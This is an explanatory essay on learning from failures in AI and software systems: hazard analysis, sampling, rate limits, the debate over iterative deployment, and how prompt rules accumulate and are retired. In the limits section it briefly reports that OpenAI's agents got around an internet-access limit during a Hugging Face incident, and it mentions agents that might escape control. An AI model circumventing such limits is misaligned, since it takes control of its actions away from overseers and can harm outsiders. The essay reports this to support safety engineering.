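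Adding tests doesn't help if they repeat the engineers' mistaken assumption. In one of Wu's incidents, 12 tests used a heading style that the live software never produced, so they passed even though users received three messages instead of four.

### Looking for failures that have not happened

Hazard analysis starts from possible harms instead of the incident log. Leveson's CAST has a forward-looking counterpart, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers draw the control structure before release and list the actions that each person or program can take. For each action, they consider what harm could follow if it doesn't happen when it should, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon.

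At the bank, one such action is the merchant team's approval of a new processor. Engineers who considered what would happen if the fraud software never received that approval could have found the hospital's problem before any patient ran into it. But they would first have had to put the merchant team on a diagram of the fraud system, and nobody thought the team belonged there. STPA makes people consider possibilities they would otherwise skip, but it can't cover parts of the system they leave off the diagram.

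Adversarial review starts from the defences and looks for ways past them. Wu recommends asking what could break without anyone noticing, and tried 16 ways of damaging the live system. Ten repeated known incidents and six tested suspected blind spots. The defences caught all 16 only after the operators added guards in response to the blind-spot tests, so the gaps those tests exposed are more useful evidence than the final perfect score.

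The operators also discovered that 67 of the checks had been doing nothing for months, after they broke something on purpose and a new check didn't catch it. The software had looked for the checks' instructions in the wrong place and run an empty piece of code instead, so the checks always passed.

People can find failures by reading the output, without first guessing what might go wrong. They found most of Wu's silent failures this way, often because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The operators now spend 30 minutes a week using the product as a customer would, with no coding allowed. They also have a language model criticise the previous day's output. This check has found real faults, including a fabrication and two of its own bugs, but it has also wrongly flagged a complete message as cut off.

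The bank's staff can read only some of the conversations. If they read 200 chosen at random each month, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of conversations. For a failure that affects 0.1%, the chance is only 18%, although 20 customers a month would experience it. Staff also have to recognise the failure, and by then a customer has already received the reply.

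Limits on what a system may do can reduce the harm from a failure that nobody predicted. Suppose the bank had required staff to approve further blocks once the classifier had blocked eight payments to one merchant in a week and those made up more than 5% of the merchant's payments. An engineer could have written this limit without knowing anything about processors. At the twelve affected merchants, the classifier would have blocked 96 payments automatically instead of 340, and staff would have reviewed the other 244 in about 12 hours.

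A drawback of such limits is that staff would also have to review the blocks during a real attack by fraudsters. The limits also help only if AI systems can't get around them, as OpenAI's agents did with the limit on internet access in the Hugging Face incident.

### The dispute over trial and error

That incident is central to an argument about whether AI companies should learn from failures at all. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches. On 3 October 2026, after resigning, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about the company's reliance on trial and error, which the company calls "iterative deployment". He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and added that the failures are growing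 in scale as systems become more capable.

Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The goal is "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his two proposals. Companies should use existing safety expertise from other industries, and before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

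According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint adds that the company is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

A better argument for iterative deployment than this reply is that real use can expose failures nobody has thought to test for. If most new failures are of this kind, as in Wu's audit, more time spent on existing tests will not find them. A small release will find them while the system has few users and limited abilities. A company that waited until it had foreseen every failure might release a much more powerful model to people with no experience of the weaker ones.

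Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that the industries Robinson admires also learned their methods from disasters that killed thousands of people. AI companies can adopt some of those lessons, such as backup systems and clear authority to stop work, without repeating the disasters. But no other industry can teach them how a new kind of model will fail.

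The Good-Turing estimate supports Robinson's claim that periodic failures are inevitable. But any method leaves some failures undiscovered, so the dispute is about how much harm the next one could do. Suppose a company's fixes halve the number of failures each year, while more capable models triple the average harm per failure. Total harm then rises by 50% a year, even though the company can truthfully report that failures are becoming rarer.

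Fixing errors afterwards also requires somebody to notice them, stop them and recover from them. The bank can try its new software with one merchant and release any wrongly blocked payment within minutes. A company can't learn this way from a failure it can't reverse, so Robinson's argument is much stronger for agents that might escape control than for a payment filter or a chatbot with a limited job.

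Testing alone could not provide the near-perfection Robinson asks for. By the earlier rule for clean runs, it would take about three million clean runs, all representative of real use, to show that a disaster occurs in fewer than one run in a million. Asianet Newsable reports that Robinson also doubts that current tests can guarantee safe behaviour after deployment.

Redundancy is a more practical approach. If two independent barriers each fail once in 1,000 runs, both fail once in a million. But if 5% of one barrier's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail about once in 20,000 runs, roughly 50 times as often. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long experience of finding such shared causes, and this may be the most useful thing they could teach AI companies.

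The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly support either side. It happened during an internal test, so a slower or smaller public release would not have prevented it. Staff had also seen warnings in May and June and let the work continue. A defender of iterative deployment could say that OpenAI had the errors it needed but failed to learn from them. Robinson could answer that people will always miss some warnings, so he wants safeguards that don't depend on people noticing them. His argument is stronger for a test that could harm outsiders, because the limits have to work on the first run.

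## Adding rules without a theory of the failure

Adding a rule against a failure is often the quickest way to stop it from returning. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried this for six weeks on a collection of personal records that three AI tools edited daily. The most common failure was out-of-date documentation. On 24 September 2026, a new check covered files that have to change together. Wrong counts of skills and scripts appeared next, and new checks dealt with those on 3 October. References to scripts by their old names then appeared, and took until 9 October to fix. On 14 October, two audits found 38 more out-of-date statements.

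Each check stopped the pattern it covered, but a different one appeared within one to nine days. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi attributes this to the documents describing files that keep changing. That accounts for all the patterns and suggests a different kind of fix, such as having a program fill in the counts or leaving them out. This wouldn't fix everything, since a program can't easily keep a description of what a script does up to date. The evidence comes from one person's files.

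### What a theory supplies

A theory of a failure explains why a whole class of failures happens. Engineers should be able to use it to predict cases nobody has seen, derive rules, and tell when a rule no longer applies.

An explanation of one incident may not account for similar incidents or predict new ones. The hospital's change of processor explains only the blocks at that hospital. The more general explanation is that the software files payment history under a code that can change, which accounts for the blocks at all twelve merchants and predicts trouble wherever else a code changes. If the bank also files history under card numbers, for example, customers who replace a lost card will lose their history, and the software will treat their usual shops as new.

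The engineers can check this by comparing the scores of 100 customers before and after they replaced their cards. If the scores jump, the engineers have found a failure before anyone complained. If they don't, the theory was too broad, and the engineers should limit it to merchants' codes. They need this check because people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any failure after it happens.

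A theory of the failure can be useful without explaining how a language model works inside. The bank's engineers know that the assistant says blocks can't be appealed when a help page describes them as final and the prompt requires definite answers. They can predict that an outdated page about refunds would cause the same kind of false statement, and test that too.

Knowing the reason for a rule also helps people write it. *ZORO* (2026), a study of a tool that helps coding agents follow rules, found that agents followed only 80% of the rules even under the best conditions. Often the rules were at fault, because agents obeyed them "to the letter" and missed what the writer meant. For example, an assistant told never to call a block "final" could still say that the bank won't reconsider. The rule "Customers can appeal any block that the bank has not already reviewed" covers both wordings.

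### Three questions for any rule

Anyone who proposes a rule after a failure should be able to answer three questions about it. Here they are for the hospital exemption and for the bank's new software:

| | "Exempt this hospital" | "Keep a merchant's history when it changes processor" |
|---|---|---|
| What mechanism does it name? | None, only a hospital | The software files history under a code that changes with the processor |
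| What new case does it predict? | None | The same wrongful blocks at a school or water company that changes processor |
| What would make it unnecessary? | The rule gives no clue | A permanent number for each merchant |

The exemption fails all three. The third failure may cause the most trouble later, because an engineer who finds the exemption in three years won't be able to tell whether deleting it would block patients' payments or close a gap that fraudsters use. If the bank adds such a rule in an emergency, it should record the rule as temporary.

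The questions don't suit every instruction. "Reply in the customer's language" states a preference and needs no theory of failure behind it.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, found that a large set of rules could do a lot but was hard to maintain. Customers ordered its VAX computers to their own specifications, and someone had to work out which parts each order needed. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page. It then brought in John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built XCON, an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human experts).

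Each rule had a condition and an action. When a condition matched XCON's working record of the order, the action added to that record, and this continued until the specification was complete. By 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The rules worked through a shared record, so an edit to one could alter which others applied. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it.

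Much of that work was probably unavoidable, because a company that sells new parts needs new rules about them. XCON is therefore poor evidence that rules added without a theory give wrong answers, and better evidence that a system can keep giving right answers while it becomes steadily harder to change.

### Corrections on top of corrections

Machine-learning systems can develop the same problem without any written rules. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes "correction cascades", in which engineers add a second model to correct the first, then perhaps a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving one model can make the whole system worse.

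Suppose the bank's classifier scores foreign payments 0.10 too high. Another team adds a small model that subtracts 0.10 from them. A fraudulent foreign payment that scores 0.95 ends up at 0.85, and the bank blocks it. A year later, engineers retrain the classifier and remove the error. The classifier now gives the same payment 0.85, but the second model still subtracts 0.10, so the bank lets the payment through at 0.75. The engineers may conclude that the retrained classifier is worse and put the old one back.

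It would have been safer to find out why foreign payments scored too high and give the classifier the information it lacked. That takes longer, and the second team may not have had permission to change the classifier.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's records include a small example of one fix leading to another. Agents on a laptop were editing old copies of files, so a timer began fetching new copies every few minutes. The timer sometimes caused conflicts while agents were working, so an added check now pauses it during those sessions.

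### How rules interact

Rules can interfere with each other without being contradictory. "Keep replies under 80 words" and "explain how to appeal each blocked payment" are both sensible, but an AI would struggle to follow both when a customer has five blocked payments.

A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 rules make 780 pairs and 200 make 19,900. If the bank ran 200 test conversations for each pair, it would need 156,000 conversations for 40 rules, which is nearly eight months of its real traffic, and almost four million for 200 rules.

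Most pairs of rules seldom matter because the two rules rarely apply at the same time. Suppose each rule applies independently to one conversation in 20. With 40 rules, the average conversation involves two rules and about two pairs. With 200 rules, it involves ten rules and about 50 pairs. Five times as many rules produce about 25 times as many chances for a conflict in each conversation.

Exceptions can make this worse. Suppose 1% of pairs of rules conflict, and engineers settle each conflict by adding an exception, which is another rule. In a set of 40 rules, a new rule conflicts with 0.4 others on average, so the engineers soon finish. Once the set has more than 100 rules, each exception causes more than one new conflict on average, so conflicts appear faster than the engineers can settle them. Narrow exceptions probably conflict less often, which would raise the limit above 100 rules.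 But few operators know their conflict rate, so most can't tell how close they are to the limit.

Few studies have measured how real rules interact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested five pairs of rules on 35 software tasks. For three pairs, the combined effect was within ten percentage points of the sum of the separate effects. In another pair, one rule alone lowered the success rate by 17 points, and adding the second rule cancelled the loss. An engineer who later deleted the second rule as useless could bring the loss back. In the last pair, the rules raised success by 3 and 6 points separately but lowered it by 3 together. With 35 tasks, three points is a single task, so this last result could easily be chance, and even the 17-point loss is only six tasks.

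*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, LaPlaca and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of an output format, a persona such as "senior software engineer", and urgent wording. *The Compound Constraint Problem* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives the results for all 27 combinations on five OpenAI models. With GPT-4o-mini, one combination scored 12.2 points lower than expected from adding the instructions' separate effects. However, no combination scored more than 3.7 points below that model's result without these instructions, so the combinations had mostly cancelled gains that the instructions produced separately. In the newer GPT-4.1 family, the combined effects were close to the sums of the separate effects or slightly better. All five models are now old, so the study is mainly a reason to test instructions together.

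### What many instructions do to current models

Since nobody can test every combination, it would help to know whether a long list of instructions generally makes a model worse. Three 2026 studies of coding agents found little sign that it does, though each measured something different.

The clearest effect of adding instructions is higher cost. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 438 tasks, with and without a file of instructions about the project. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%, but chance could explain any of these changes. The model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

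The extra cost arose because agents followed the instructions they were given. Agents with instruction files ran more tests and read more files. They used a software tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. An unnecessary instruction can therefore cost money every time an agent follows it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention.

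Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, with different sets of rules on 58 tasks that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% with no rules, and 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or three rule files picked at random from the internet. Rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. The researchers suggest that having rules makes the model more careful, regardless of their content.

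If they are right, an operator could add a rule after a failure, see an improvement and wrongly credit the rule's content. The bank could check for this by comparing each new rule with an irrelevant one of the same length.

But the evidence that rules helped at all is weak. No set of rules differed significantly from having none. The researchers' evidence is that all seven sets beat the no-rule result, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They weren't, because all seven used the same no-rule run, and a low score by chance on that run would make every set look good. In a second experiment on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules. The best sets beat that figure by only 3.5 points, and at least three fell below it.

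The second experiment also varied the number of rules from none to 50, and the success rate stayed between 59% and 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers don't need to prune their files aggressively. This advice is reasonable if the only goal is to solve the task. But the result doesn't show that the agent obeyed all 50 rules, because the tests only checked whether the software worked.

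McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how often coding agents followed instructions in 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main instruction was to begin every function (a named block of code) with a particular comment, which agents never wrote without the instruction. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable effect on compliance, which stayed between 60% and 68%. In some sessions, a second file contained an instruction not to put such comments inside functions. This had no detectable effect either, as compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it.

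These results are more useful for judging the effect of a long file than of a long list of rules, because McMillan scored only one trivial instruction and treated the rest of the file as padding. An agent that follows one rule equally well in a long file might still struggle to follow 40 that all apply to its task. Even with this simple instruction, an agent could fail to comply in about a third of functions. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, though the pattern varied between tasks and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis.

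None of these studies tested a customer-service assistant. They give the bank a reason not to worry much about the length of the prompt, but it can't learn from them whether two of its rules conflict.

### The case for adding rules one at a time

An operator may have dozens of failures and no theory that explains them, and customers shouldn't have to wait for one. Adding a rule for each failure can work without a theory. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a software team that did this and saw none of the forbidden errors again in 11 recorded sessions. Specific rules worked better than broad ones, and new colleagues benefited from the whole set immediately. With only 11 sessions recorded, though, an error could still occur in up to 24% of sessions. The result also covers only errors for which the team already had a rule.

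Around 1990, Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who had worked on a medical expert system in Australia, proposed a more careful version of this approach called ripple-down rules. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert leaves the rule unchanged and adds an exception that applies only to cases where that rule gave the answer. The system also stores the case that prompted the exception. To write the exception, the expert compares the new case with the one stored under the old rule and chooses a feature that distinguishes them.

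Suppose the bank used handwritten rules and, after a fake electronics shop stole $900, added one that blocks large payments to unknown merchants. The rule then wrongly blocks a payment to the hospital. The expert compares the two cases, sees that the hospital has the same company registration number as a merchant the patient has paid before, and adds an exception that allows payments where the numbers match. The exception can affect only payments that the old rule would have blocked, so the expert needs to check it only against the cases stored with that rule. If there are five, the expert makes five checks, even if the bank has 200 other rules.

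This solves much of the problem of interactions, but it doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The hospital's name also distinguishes it from the fake shop, so "exempt this hospital" would be a valid exception, but the bank would then need 11 more for the other merchants. The expert may also have to enter the same knowledge several times, because an exception to one rule doesn't fix the same mistake in another.

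Common law, which courts develop through their decisions, also grows case by case. Judges give reasons, and later courts follow them unless the new case differs in a way that matters. For much of the nineteenth century, a manufacturer whose carelessness injured someone was usually liable only to its direct customer. In 1852, New York's highest court made an exception for a mislabelled poison because it was so dangerous. Later courts had to decide whether a scaffold or a coffee urn was dangerous in the same way. The exceptions led to a general theory 64 years later, when the same court decided *MacPherson v. Buick*, a case about a car whose wheel had collapsed. The court held that a manufacturer must take care if its product would foreseeably endanger people when badly made.

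Ripple-down rules and common law both keep the original case with the rule, limit how far an exception reaches, and compare each new case with earlier ones. Ripple-down rules settle conflicts by a fixed order, and in common law a higher court can overrule a lower one. A list of instructions in a prompt has none of these features unless somebody adds them. The model reads the whole list at once, so an exception meant for one rule can affect how it follows another.

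The bank could have software load only the rules that apply to each conversation, but choosing them gets harder as the list grows. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections into rules for coding agents, tested this on 16 tasks. When the list grew from 47 rules to 497, the system found 80.0% of the relevant rules, down from 93.3%, and 70.2% of the rules it chose were relevant, down from 84.8%.

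Stored cases can also show when a theory is overdue. If the bank had added an exception for each of the twelve merchants and kept the payment that prompted each one, an engineer could have compared the payments and seen that all twelve involved a familiar merchant with a new processor. The bank could require this comparison before anyone adds a third exception to the same rule.

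## Why rules are rarely deleted, and how to retire them

An engineer at the bank can add a rule to the assistant's prompt in a minute, but deleting one takes longer because somebody first has to find out whether the assistant still needs it. An engineer who deletes a rule will also be blamed if the deletion brings back an old failure, while nobody gets blamed for leaving a useless rule in place.

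*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the result in coding agents' instruction files by following 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 public software projects. Over a file's life, the number of instructions rose by 226% on average, though some files shrank. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one in ten had at least 131.

About 67% of the instructions that disappeared were removed in wholesale rewrites, where a single commit (a saved set of edits) deleted at least three-quarters of the file. A developer who starts again doesn't have to judge each instruction separately. But the files soon grew again. Chakrabarti examined 52 files with long enough histories before and after their first rewrite. For every 100 instructions just before the rewrite, these files typically had 27 just after it and 39 ten commits later. They gained fewer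 instructions per commit than before the rewrite, but grew faster relative to their size.

Some of this regrowth came from developers restoring old instructions. In 60% of these cases, a rewrite had removed the instruction.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* examined 504 rule changes in real projects and found that only nine were deletions of obsolete or redundant rules. The researchers classified only 32 as corrections, of which 22 were additions. Most of the other changes extended the rules to new parts of a project, gave the AI more background or kept the rules up to date. Yet 77 of the 99 developers surveyed gave correcting the AI as a reason for changing rules, which they typically did by adding a prohibition. The researchers suspect that developers remember the frustrating errors best.

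### A model of forgetting

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people can safely delete a rule only if it is unnecessary and they still know why somebody added it. Suppose a rule is unnecessary with probability *s*, and the chance that anyone can recover its reason shrinks by a constant factor with each commit. At an age of *a* commits, the chance that somebody deletes the rule is then

*h*(*a*) = *s* × e^(−*ba*)

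where *b* is the rate of forgetting. Chakrabarti's estimates are 0.072 for *s* and 0.222 for *b*. A rule therefore has a 5.8% chance of deletion at the first commit after its arrival. The chance halves about every three commits and is below 1% after ten.

To find the share of rules that nobody ever deletes, multiply the chances of surviving each commit: (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × (1 − *h*(3)), and so on. Because *h* shrinks so quickly, the later factors are almost exactly 1, and the product settles at 0.745. Call this share *S*. If developers add *A* rules per commit, then after *t* commits the file contains about

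*A* × *S* × *t*

rules. With six additions per commit, an illustrative figure, that makes 6 × 0.745 × 50, or about 224 rules after 50 commits. (There will also be about seven recent rules that somebody will eventually delete.)

If nobody forgot the reasons, the chance of deletion would stay at 7.2% per commit. The average rule would last about 14 commits, and the file would level off at about 83 rules. In this model, the file grows without limit because people forget the reasons for its rules.

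The 74.5% figure is less certain than it looks. It excludes rewrites, so it applies only to the growth between them, and it extrapolates from files whose histories are often short. In another estimate from the same paper, the chance of deletion falls by about 4% per commit, rather than the 20% used in the model. Old rules may also survive because they are the useful ones, though Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and it fitted the data worse than forgetting did. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as forgetting would predict, but they may have been reluctant to delete a colleague's work.

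Someone who doesn't know the reason for a rule can still delete it and test whether it is needed, but if two rules prevent the same failure, deleting either one alone does no harm. Chakrabarti points out that a complete check would have to cover every possible subset of the rules, and 39 rules have about 550 billion subsets. Finding the smallest set that works requires that complete check. An engineer who would settle for a smaller set can delete one rule at a time, run the tests after each deletion, and restore the rule if they fail. Once the first of two overlapping rules is gone, deleting the second should make the tests fail, so the engineer will know to keep it. This takes 39 rounds.

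### Rules at a university

Organisations accumulated rules long before they had AI agents. *The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) studied the written rules of Stanford University from 1891 to 1987. According to Vakkuri's review, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002), new rules outnumbered abolished ones, but the total did not grow exponentially. Abolishing a rule also made room for new ones, much as Chakrabarti's files filled up again after a rewrite.

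More encouragingly, Schulz (1998) found that the more rules a large American research university had, the more slowly it produced new ones. Schulz's explanation is that existing rules already covered many of the problems that came up.

Among Chakrabarti's files, by contrast, one with twice as many instructions gained about 10% more new ones per commit. One possible reason for the difference is that university rules often need a committee's approval, which takes more effort than typing a line into a file. Another is that an agent may not follow a rule it already has, so the failure returns and somebody writes a second rule about it.

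### An experiment with recorded reasons

Chakrabarti tested whether recorded reasons would stop the growth, using IFEval, a benchmark whose tasks have requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. One copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the tasks, and another maintained the first copy's prompt without seeing the requirements. After each answer, the maintainer received only vague complaints, such as that the word count was off, and could then add or delete instructions. Each round used a fresh copy as the maintainer, which knew nothing about earlier rounds except what the prompt contained.

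In one version of the experiment, maintainers attached a comment to each instruction to explain it to their successors. The copy that answered the tasks never saw these comments. The results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks were:

| | Instructions in the final prompt | Excess over IFEval's own instructions | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
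| Comments with reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The reasons removed nearly all the excess without making the answers worse. But the answers in every version were poor compared with those the same model gave when it had IFEval's own instructions, which met 85.6% of the requirements.

The prompts without comments were three times as long and did just as well, so the extra instructions caused no measurable harm here. They may have caused some in a shorter test where Claude Opus 5 maintained the prompts. In that test, the prompts without comments grew to nearly seven times their original length. Those with comments were much shorter and met about 8 percentage points more of the requirements, though the margin of error was almost as large as the gain.

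The successful comments recorded the complaint that had prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and the guesses already ruled out. When maintainers instead wrote free-form notes about their strategy, almost all the benefit disappeared.

The bank should be cautious about applying these results to its own prompt. The tasks had only two or three requirements, which never changed, and the maintainer got frequent feedback on them. The experiment had no rules for events that happen once a year. Chakrabarti also ran the 51-round comparison only once, with models from one company.

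A smaller test used real instruction files from 11 projects, with an average of 111 instructions. A model reconstructed the reasons for them from each project's history, and a second model used those reasons to decide what to delete. Claude Haiku 4.5 then attempted 37 later tasks from the same projects:

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
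| Before any deletions | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| After a model pruned it without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| After a model pruned it with reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

Pruning with reasons did better than the other two ways of shortening the file, but only about two points better than leaving it alone. The scoring also covered only the instructions that had survived the project's own rewrite, so the model lost no points for deleting a useful instruction that the project had also deleted. Still, the test suggests that a bank with a good change history could recover some of the reasons that were never written down.

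### Replaying old failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw similar growth in the rules for a collection of personal records, which went from 4,921 words to 17,366 in the first 18 days. A size limit on the main rule file shortened that file, but much of the text moved into others. Two days after the peak, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi merged and shortened the rules by hand, cutting them by 32%. Over the next three weeks they grew by 27%, or about 155 words a day. At that rate, they would have returned to their peak in another two weeks.

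The study logged 118 failures. The fix was a written rule for 23, code for 38, and only a correction of the document or record concerned for the other 57. At least 39 failures recurred in some form, eight did not, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. One repeat was enough to count as a recurrence, while a success needed at least a week without one, so these figures don't mean that most fixes failed. The count also depends on how hard people looked, since audits on a single day found 35 of the 48 failures involving out-of-date documentation.

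To test whether five of the old fixes still made a difference, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then restored the files to their state just before each fix and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeat the original task three times with the fix and three times without it.

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old totals in the documentation | Hard check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
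| Quoted a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a letter | Hard check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ran a command that erased unsaved notes | Hard check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Only the failure with the old totals returned. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can remain after the failures they were written for have stopped. That is plausible, but three runs per condition are too few to show that a failure is gone. At the usual 95% confidence level, three runs without a failure are compatible with any failure rate up to 63%.

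Two of the three clean results are also weak evidence of whether the fix is still needed. In the test with the letter, a written ban on the dash was in place both with and without the hard check. In the test with the unsaved notes, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the check had nothing to block. Only the rule about reversed decisions was tested directly, in three runs. The original failures had also happened with other models, so they may not show how Sonnet's behaviour has changed.

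The fifth test failed because the agent read the current date from the computer. Deadlines in the old files looked imminent, and another rule told the agent to postpone non-essential work, so it did not attempt the task. An engineer who replays an old case has to set the clock back too. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did attempt the task, and it overestimated the time in two of three runs with the rule being tested and two of three without it. Three runs are again too few to settle whether the rule works, but a replay can reveal a rule that never worked.

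More runs would have been affordable. The main 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 300 runs without one rule would have cost about $36.

### What to record with each rule

Suppose the bank's rule about appeals did reduce the 0.5% of false denials that remained after staff deleted the outdated help page, so the bank kept it. The engineer who adds the rule should store a record like this with it:

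| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Customers can appeal any block that the bank has not already reviewed |
| Failure | The assistant told patients that no appeal existed |
| Reason | Some false denials remained after staff deleted the outdated page |
| Model | The exact version in use when the engineer added the rule |
| Evidence | Failure rates with and without the rule, and the conversations used |
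| When to delete it | A new model gives no more false denials without the rule than with it |
| Next review | The next model upgrade, or in six months if that comes first |
| Owner | One named person |

The reason for a rule is the most important thing to record, and it should include the engineers' theory of the failure if they have one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the model version and a date for retesting, because otherwise nothing alerts anyone that an upgrade has made a rule obsolete.

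The assistant shouldn't see the record. When Chakrabarti showed the comments to the model that answered the tasks, the prompts ended up longer and the answers were no better. The bank can keep the records in a separate file or have its software remove them before sending the prompt.

Business Psychology reports that Schulz favours automatic expiry dates, so that a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. At the bank, a missed date should alert the rule's owner but leave the rule in place. Otherwise, customers could lose a protection they need just because the owner was busy that week.

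### Testing rules after an upgrade

The best time to look for obsolete rules is when the bank changes models, because it has to rerun its tests then anyway. The engineers should first test the new model with all the existing rules, so that they don't mistake a fault in the new model for the effect of deleting a rule.

The engineers can then remove ten rules whose reasons no longer seem to apply and run the tests again. If the results are as good as before, they can delete all ten. If not, they put five back and repeat the tests until they find the rules that still matter. Removing rules in groups takes fewer tests and reveals failures that two overlapping rules had each been preventing. But each test still needs enough runs to detect a failure that the bank would care about.

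Duplicate rules are easier to retire. The rule in the record above could replace two separate instructions, one not to call a block final and one to mention appeals, as long as the engineer carries over their failures, tests and exceptions.

A model can help find candidates for deletion, but it will miss some. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had models look for 47 known out-of-date statements in the documentation. On average, a single run of the best model found half of them, and nine runs across three models all missed the same 12.

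Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions. After approval, the bank should release the shorter prompt in stages and archive the deleted rules with their records. If a failure returns, an engineer can restore the old rule in minutes without rediscovering why it existed.

The rules are worth reviewing at each upgrade, though probably not every week, because somebody has to understand every remaining rule before changing the prompt, and any of them may conflict with the next one added. Model performance and computing costs are weaker reasons to delete rules. Studies have found little sign that long lists make current models worse at their tasks, and if a rule costs the bank $10 a month in computing, a $400 afternoon of an engineer's time spent removing it would take more than three years to pay for itself.

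### Safeguards that never fire

The bank should not use this procedure to remove a safeguard against rare and severe harm. Suppose a hard check stops the software from transferring a merchant's history without the merchant team's approval, and it has blocked nothing in three years. If a criminal would attempt fraud this way once every 20 years on average, there was an 86% chance that the check would block nothing in that time. If one such fraud would cost $2 million, the check saves an average of $100,000 a year and may cost only a few hundred dollars to maintain.

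Replays are a poor guide here because a handful of them will rarely reproduce a rare event. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, the agent never tried the command that had erased the notes. But in ordinary work, the same guard program blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the files' shared history.

A hard check can log each block in this way, but a written rule leaves no record because nobody sees what the model would have done without it. This is another reason to convert an important written rule into a hard check, and to delete the written version only once the check works. Some developers may already do this with security rules. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* found that these rules seldom changed, but 13 of the 21 changes were deletions. The researchers suggest that developers had turned to dedicated security tools, though they didn't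 confirm this for each project.

A safeguard that the bank keeps may still need changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard missed some forms of the command that had erased the notes, and it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. The bank should occasionally trigger each safeguard on purpose, in a copy of the system, to confirm it still works.

### Retiring tests

Teams should usually keep a regression test after deleting the rule it was written for. Once the bank deletes its rule about appeals, the test will show whether a later model needs the rule again, so it is still useful even if it has passed for two years. If the test takes too long to run, the bank can run it before each model upgrade and skip it for minor releases.

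The bank can delete a test when the behaviour it checks is no longer required. For example, if the bank stops accepting appeals by phone, a test that requires the assistant to give the phone number will fail correct answers. The engineer should check who made that decision before deleting the test, because a failing test can also mean that somebody changed the service by mistake.

Two tests may also duplicate each other. Engineers can check for this by introducing faults on purpose, as they do to confirm that a test can fail. If one test catches every fault that the other catches, and both come from the same kind of failure, engineers can keep only the broader test in the bank. They should keep the other test's original case in the archive, since the next fault that matters may not be one they thought to introduce.
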